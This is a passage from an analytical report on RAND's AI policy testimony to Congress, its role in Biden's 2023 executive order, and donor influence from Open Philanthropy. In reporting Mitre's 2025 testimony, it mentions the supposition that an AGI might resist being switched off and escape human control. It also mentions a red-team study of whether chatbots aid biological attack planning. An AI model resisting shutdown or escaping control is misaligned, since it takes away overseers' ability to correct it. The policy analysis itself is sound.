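Dewey Murdick, who led Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagreed. He said the barrier to getting information was already extremely low, so chatbots might matter less than people feared, and measures such as screening DNA orders probably deserved higher priority. Alstott also wanted DNA screening, but the two differed over how much a government would gain by restricting the models. That depends on whether the models provide information people couldn't easily find elsewhere.

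The third witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gave an example that also makes it harder to believe that information is the only remaining barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained scientists, repeatedly tried to use anthrax and other pathogens in the 1990s but failed. But Allen concluded that the cult had got through many of the steps with a small staff, and that gene editing had since become much easier. RAND's red-team study and the 2025 trial with novices fit Murdick's view of the models available at the time.

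Allen also pointed out that existing DNA screening controls rely largely on lists of known pathogens, and AI might help someone design one that is on no list. Alstott's request to screen for "pathogenic potential" would cover new designs in principle, but Allen thought the government still needed to fund research on how to recognise them.

The senators were more worried than sceptical. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, said he was closer to being "terrified" of AI than to thinking it would improve everything. He also said that he understood about half of the recommendations, and that it was unrealistic to expect senators to work out the stages of AI development and draft a bill around them. He suggested putting one person or agency in charge and letting them hire specialists.

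Alstott agreed that this was the main gap. He said existing departments could handle most uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and medicine, but no part of government had clear authority over an AI that was "predictably going to get millions of people killed". He suggested several bodies that could hold that authority, including a new independent agency and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy.

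Murdick preferred to start smaller. He recommended mandatory and voluntary reporting of AI incidents, stronger auditing, and a catalogue of agencies' existing powers. If Congress created a new body, he wanted its budget to grow in stages, because a new organisation with too much money makes mistakes, and he wanted it to avoid getting too close to the companies it oversaw. His case for mandatory reporting looks stronger since the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. The legal protection Alstott proposed for companies that share problems would encourage disclosure but could not compel it.

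James Lankford, another Republican, asked the witnesses to define "responsible AI", since Congress would eventually have to legislate. Alstott answered that the phrase was as vague as "responsible cars" and that lawmakers should name the harms they cared about, starting with the largest threats to national security and public safety. Lankford wanted to agree on values first and build on them instead of restricting particular uses. He also disliked Allen's suggestion that agencies should have flexibility over how they handle data. He might also have objected to a compute threshold that officials could revise, since it would need some of the same flexibility.

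Hassan wanted to go further than RAND by eventually restricting AI hardware to running only "fundamentally safe" systems. Murdick said nobody yet had a clear idea of how to build such a control. When Hassan asked what research would help, Alstott suggested interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it makes decisions. He warned that interpretability would work in the long run only if it advanced as fast as the models.

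### Mitre and AGI

RAND's testimony to the Senate Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee in March 2025 had AGI in its title. Mitre described the five problems he had set out with Joel Predd and suggested using them to judge the next National Defense Strategy. The problems are a way of organising possible dangers, though Mitre said RAND's work had "revealed" them. His testimony includes no new experiment or estimate of how likely any of them is. In his written statement, he supported his warning about loss of control by citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to another Senate subcommittee.

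In a RAND video about the testimony, Mitre says that proper experiments with current models would require enough computing power and the right networks. He also wants officials to plan for emergencies, such as a loss of control or China unexpectedly taking the lead.

The hearing was about using AI for cyber operations, and the other two witnesses came from companies that sell AI to governments. The chairman, Mike Rounds, mentioned the recent release of the Chinese model DeepSeek. He warned that without quick action the United States would be "playing catch up", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025). Jacky Rosen, the senior Democrat, was more cautious. She said the country was working in "a new world without guardrails", but she also wanted to leave room for innovation.

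Dan Tadross of Scale AI called the AI race between the United States and China "neck and neck". He said China led on data, the two were level on algorithms, and the United States was still ahead on computing power. He wanted the Pentagon to commit to widespread use of AI within five years, including what he called "agentic warfare", and complained that it had spent years on research, pilot projects and guidance telling staff not to use AI. China had spent at least $1.2 billion on labelling data in a year, he said, while the United States had spent less than $100 million. Data labelling is a large part of Scale's business, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise it.

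Mitre and Tadross both wanted the armed forces to use more AI. Mitre also warned that a race could lead to conflict, while Tadross, in his opening statement, described the race only as something to win. In his written statement, Mitre said that an AGI might resist being turned off and used the term "loss-of-control". In his spoken opening, he left out that passage and said only that an AGI might act "beyond human control".

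### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The table compares the statements whose requests are described above.

| Subject | Matheny, March and April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Mitre, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Consider a framework; require laboratories to improve security | Assess powerful models and hold back unsafe ones | No new rules requested |
| Computing power | Consider tracking hardware; restrict exports | Report large clusters and check who uses them | Give the military enough to experiment |
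| China | May steal American models or build on American technology | A competitor to communicate with "responsibly" | May take the lead by surprise |
| AGI | Discussed only when a senator asked | "Progressively more general intelligence" listed among the threats | The main subject |
| Loss of control | Safeguards against AI that misbehaves | Warned of "unanticipated behaviors" | Named as an emergency to plan for |

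Between 2023 and 2025, RAND's warnings to Congress became broader but its requests became less demanding. Alstott described models that might help terrorists and wanted the government to be able to stop their release. Mitre described machines that might escape human control and asked the government to understand them, experiment with them and make plans. Anyone who takes Mitre's fourth problem seriously has at least as much reason to want Alstott's assessments, because a dangerous system is easier to stop before release than after it escapes.

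The difference is partly due to the audience. Alstott was addressing a subcommittee on emerging threats, while Mitre was addressing an Armed Services subcommittee at a hearing on military cyber operations. But Matheny had asked that same Armed Services subcommittee in 2023 for security requirements and chip controls that do not appear in Mitre's statement, so the committee's remit can't explain the whole change.

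Two months before Mitre testified, President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI, so a request for similar rules would probably have failed. Mitre may also have avoided asking for regulation because it would have divided the people he and Predd hoped to bring together. RAND researchers were still recommending one of its earlier ideas, stronger protection for model weights, in their 2025 work on loss-of-control emergencies.

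### Which requests became policy?

The closest match between the testimony and later policy is Alstott's figure of 10^26 operations. Six weeks after he testified, Biden's executive order used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses it too. Biden's order also covered large computing clusters and the screening of synthetic DNA, but it left out the most demanding part of Alstott's plan, which was to let officials hold back an unsafe model.

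The shared number doesn't show that the testimony caused either policy. The number was round and just above the largest models of 2023, so anyone who wanted to regulate the next generation might have chosen it. RAND had also advised the White House directly, so its ideas could have reached the order without the hearing.

Matheny's request can't have led to the export controls on chips, because the government had introduced the main ones in October 2022. Allen told Hassan's subcommittee that these controls were among the administration's most important foreign policy decisions. He also said the agency enforcing them had only 300 people, while one Chinese chip company had reportedly had 800 people working for more than two years to replace American technology. A register of large computing clusters would face the same problem if nobody had the time or knowledge to check it.

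Congress was still drafting AI legislation in 2026. The first part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June by two House members, covers the governance of frontier AI (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). In 2023, Romney had doubted that senators could write such a bill.

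## Who pays for the work, and did donors influence it?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about AI catastrophe, gave RAND at least $32 million over roughly two years from April 2023 and let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend it. The money helped determine what RAND studied, but no public evidence shows that donors decided its researchers' conclusions. Critics have a better case about conflicts of interest in RAND's work on federal policy. RAND staff helped with President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and Matheny was by then a trustee of Anthropic, one of the companies the order was likely to affect.

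### Open Philanthropy's gifts

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant descriptions in the table come from Open Philanthropy, and the dates come from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation.

| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme and a research fund |
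| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new China center |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and the research fund |
| Probably July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

The two gifts of $2.5 million are separate. Open Philanthropy says the 2024 gift followed its support of April 2023, while Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* says the other followed support in July 2024. The July 2024 support was probably the $5 million gift, which Open Philanthropy doesn't date.

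Reported totals for 2023 differ because they include different gifts. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October, mentions the April gift and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, a total of $15.5 million. Senator Ted Cruz later cited $16 million, the sum of the April and October gifts. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* gives $25 million, close to the total of all three. Adding the biosecurity gift to the table would bring Open Philanthropy's support to $42 million.

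RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. The three gifts that year were about 7 per cent of its revenue. If revenue stayed at that level, the whole $42 million was about 4 per cent of RAND's revenue over three years, so RAND could have survived without it.

The AI programme depended much more on gifts. RAND's revenue is roughly $175,000 per employee, so $6 million would support about 34 people for a year. This crude estimate suggests that a gift too small to matter to RAND as a whole could pay for most of a research center.

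The work has other funders besides Open Philanthropy. The Audacious Project is the main funder of Canary. Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn also support the Global and Emerging Risks division. RAND pays for its AGI center with gifts and "income from operations", meaning money it earns from its other work. It paid for the 2018 study of AI and nuclear war the same way.

### Effective altruism at RAND

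Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Some focus on global health or animal welfare, and others on preventing catastrophes that could end humanity, including any that AI might cause.

Open Philanthropy is closely aligned with the movement and funds all these causes. It lists its $5 million gift to RAND alongside a trial of mosquito nets in Côte d'Ivoire and campaigns for farm animals in Latin America and Southeast Asia.

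Matheny had links to the effective altruism movement before he joined RAND. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quotes a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions" that they should be picking. He said that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that working for a government contractor or a think tank was another way to affect policy.

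In December 2023 Politico described Matheny and Jeff Alstott, then head of TASP, as "well-known effective altruists". VentureBeat reported that RAND's study on securing model weights had five authors, all with strong connections to effective altruism. One of them, Sella Nevo, had written in an online profile that he was "excited about almost anything EA-related".

Nevo replied that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. This is a good explanation of the connections, but they are still relevant because people who learned about AI risk in the same community may also have learned the same assumptions about which dangers matter most.

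The Daily Beast mentions accusations from inside RAND that it had an effective-altruist agenda. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News in 2025 that AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached the subject, and that its researchers studied opportunities as well as threats.

That is true of much of RAND's work, including Jim Mitre's national security case for preparing for AGI. But several of the people who built the programme shared important beliefs with its largest known donor. Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift partly because Matheny's past work had impressed it.

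### What RAND contributed to Biden's order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Politico reported on 15 December that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which covers safety and security. That account appears in Cruz's 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published.

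RAND described its role more modestly, saying it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said that RAND's purpose was to research important topics and share the results with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). DailyAI also writes that RAND's work included drafting the final documents, but that claim comes from a second-hand summary of Politico's report and goes further than Cruz's.

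The two accounts may describe the same documents, since an initial recommendation can be a page of draft text. To find out how much RAND wrote, someone would have to compare its drafts with the order. In 2025 a RAND spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had provided expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. Matheny had earlier acknowledged that RAND helped, which is consistent with the spokesperson's statement if he meant his staff.

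Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor the Meselson Center was directly involved. He also said companies had already agreed to the order's provisions on securing model weights, in voluntary commitments they made to the White House months before RAND published its report. So at least one rule that looks like RAND's idea had another source.

RAND's involvement in AI rules had begun earlier that year. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email to Politico and said that Alstott wanted to keep the plan private because it wasn't final.

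Alstott probably held these views before Open Philanthropy's first gift arrived, although the email dates from the same month and the timing looks suspicious. A detailed plan takes time to write, and he had worked on technology and security in the White House before he joined RAND.

### How closely did the order follow RAND's proposals?

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations Alstott made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The table compares those recommendations with the order's text (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023) and combines Alstott's two proposals on synthetic DNA.

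| Subject | Alstott's proposal | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Report them, secure them and check who uses them; for example, those with over 10,000 advanced chips | Report those able to do 10^20 operations per second |
| Theft of models | Require security for models trained with over 10^26 operations | Require developers above the same threshold to report their security measures |
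| Dangerous models | Independent assessment, with power to hold back a model | Report the results of safety tests |
| Sharing safety problems | Legal protection for those who share | No general legal protection |
| Synthetic DNA | Require providers to check customers and screen orders | Develop a screening system and apply it through federal research funding |

Cruz was right that the order dealt with most of the same subjects. Its threshold for models, 10^26 operations, was identical. But Alstott wanted the government to require security and stop unsafe releases, while the order mostly required companies to tell the government what they were doing.

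The threshold for clusters was also much higher than Alstott's example. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 of 2023's leading chips to reach 10^20 operations per second. Counting the chips' faster, less precise arithmetic would lower that number, but not to 10,000. The order also counted only machines in a single data center linked by fast connections. A company could have spent most of a year training a covered model on 10,000 chips without reporting the cluster, though it would still have had to report the model.

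In some places the order went beyond Alstott's list. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. This partly closed the gap Alstott's threshold left for specialised biological models. RAND may have contributed to the lower threshold in its drafts, but it isn't among the six ideas Alstott presented to the Senate.

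### Who would have benefited from the rules?

Some critics thought the rules RAND favoured would protect the leading AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had testified beside Matheny that March, made a similar argument. He also feared that Congress would get only "one shot" at AI legislation and would use it on speculative dangers.

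Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended at least four of the gifts to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in October 2023. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his investment to philanthropy.

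Levine argued that rules for frontier models would put the costs on companies with vast resources, and so help smaller competitors. The argument is convincing for the order's reporting rules, because small developers fell below the threshold and any company that could afford a training run of 10^26 operations could almost certainly afford the paperwork. It is less convincing for licensing, because an official could delay a new competitor or refuse it a licence. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners", so Alstott is unlikely to have written his plan to please Anthropic.

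Matheny's own tie to Anthropic was harder to defend. In September 2023, the month before Biden signed the order, he became one of five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of its directors. Hiday said that RAND had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee".

That deals with the risk that he might profit, but a person can favour an organisation without owning part of it. Matheny had some responsibility for how Anthropic was run while his staff advised on rules that could apply to it. It would have been better to avoid this, even if it didn't affect the advice. According to VentureBeat, his term was due to end on 31 December 2023, so Cruz's letter, which described him as a current trustee nine months later, was probably out of date.

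### The criticism in Congress and under Trump

At first, members of both parties were concerned about how the government chose AI safety research. On 14 December 2023, the day before Politico's report, three Democrats and three Republicans in senior posts on the House Science Committee wrote to the federal standards agency NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, presents the letter as a call for care in funding research.

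Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent a more partisan letter in September 2024. He saw the order as part of a Democratic effort to control speech. He accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media, and cited RAND's contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for research on misinformation. The government paid for that research, so it isn't evidence either way about Open Philanthropy's influence.

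Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. His letter mostly demanded evidence. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship*, he made five requests, including requests for a full account of RAND's role and a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023. Those records would be much better evidence than the personal connections he mainly relied on.

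President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. That September, Fox News described Matheny as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI policy. An unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and in organisations that work for it. The 2017 speech shows that Matheny wanted effective altruists to take such jobs, but not that he placed anyone in one. Fox relied on the anonymous official for that claim.

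RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and thought a wide range of views was essential. The spokesperson also said that much of RAND's analysis of Trump's AI policies focused on key parts of his AI Action Plan, and mentioned work on secure data centers and energy for AI. RAND's research on how to power more AI suggests that it does not simply want to stop the technology.

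In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, widened the attack to the whole movement. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruists. People have ordinary reasons to worry about AI, such as losing their jobs, so distrust is poor evidence of a plot.

The Trump administration later adopted some similar ideas. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, certain tasks in a 2026 executive order resemble those in Biden's. The new order expands voluntary national-security oversight of frontier models but does not require licensing. This is hard to attribute to effective altruists, whom Trump's supporters had attacked, and it suggests that officials who disagree about most things can reach similar conclusions once models become capable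 enough.

### Did donors choose the topics?

Open Philanthropy chose to fund work on advanced AI, and RAND then did much more of it. Open Philanthropy listed even its $10.5 million gift under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", although part of the money went to a graduate school and a center on China.

RAND's rules promise that donors have no influence over "research findings or recommendations", but make no such promise about which subjects it studies. Every RAND client influences the choice of subjects, but the Air Force usually asks for advice it will use itself, whereas Open Philanthropy paid for advice to other people.

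Matheny could pick the projects, which limited the donors' control. But Open Philanthropy gave its money in a series of gifts, so he also had to consider whether the next one would come. A donor in that position can influence the work without giving instructions, by funding a president whose priorities it likes and stopping if they change.

Venkatasubramanian's objection is strongest here. If donors pay for research on catastrophe and nobody pays for research on bias in hiring software, officials will hear more about catastrophe even if every study is honest. Hiday answered that researchers can discuss both. RAND has indeed studied lost jobs and propaganda in its AGI games, but its staff time is limited, and the gifts affected how RAND used it.

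### Did donors control the findings?

RAND's safeguards include reviewing research before publication, screening projects for conflicts of interest, and disclosing who paid for published work. These rules make interference harder, but RAND's own description of them is weak evidence that they were followed, so it is more useful to look at the results.

RAND's red-team study found that the language models of 2023 gave no measurable help in planning a biological attack, which is not a result that a donor who wanted to frighten officials would have ordered. RAND published it in January 2024, three months after Open Philanthropy's $10.5 million gift. Open Philanthropy gave at least $8.5 million more after July 2024, so the result did not end its support. The 2025 extinction study's sceptical finding about nuclear weapons was also awkward for anyone who wanted a simple warning.

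This test works only if donors helped pay for the studies. They probably did, since RAND usually funds such research from gifts and its own income when no client has commissioned it. The most sceptical judgement about an AI takeover can't be used in this test because it comes from the government-funded 2024 hazard assessment.

The sceptical results are good evidence that donors did not dictate conclusions, but they can't rule out subtler effects, such as a researcher softening a sentence or dropping a project that might annoy a funder. Open Philanthropy also had its own reasons to want honest results. If chatbots don't help terrorists much, a grantmaker trying to prevent catastrophe would do better to spend its money elsewhere.

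The clearest case of RAND staff overstating a danger came when Alstott told senators that existing AI could help non-state groups cause pandemics. RAND had not yet finished studying the question. He may have relied on evidence he couldn't share, but it is at least as likely that he relied on his prior beliefs. RAND's formal review did not cover testimony or the licensing plan he had circulated privately. If shared beliefs biased RAND's advice, the bias was more likely to appear in testimony and private proposals than in its reports.

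### Was the influence on government improper?

RAND has advised officials since the 1940s, and Nevo complained that Politico had made such advice sound like a conspiracy. "It is literally what we do," he told VentureBeat. Biden's staff were free to reject the advice, and the order left out Alstott's strongest proposal. None of the published accounts shows that a donor told RAND what to put in the order, or that anyone at RAND broke a law.

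The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes a similar distinction about Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Matheny and another official had ties to the center while they worked in government. The newspaper criticized such ties but accepted that they did not prove that the center or its donors dictated the officials' opinions.

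Secrecy is a more serious problem than the advice itself. Alstott wanted to keep his licensing plan private, and RAND's part in the order attracted wide attention only after Biden signed it. Critics therefore had little chance to challenge RAND's assumptions or ask about Matheny's place on Anthropic's trust while officials were still writing the rules.

RAND already discloses who pays for its published research. It could also disclose who pays when its staff draft rules for officials, and publish the drafts once the government has acted. Doing so for the order would have let the public see how much of it RAND wrote, though it would not have satisfied people who object to effective altruism.
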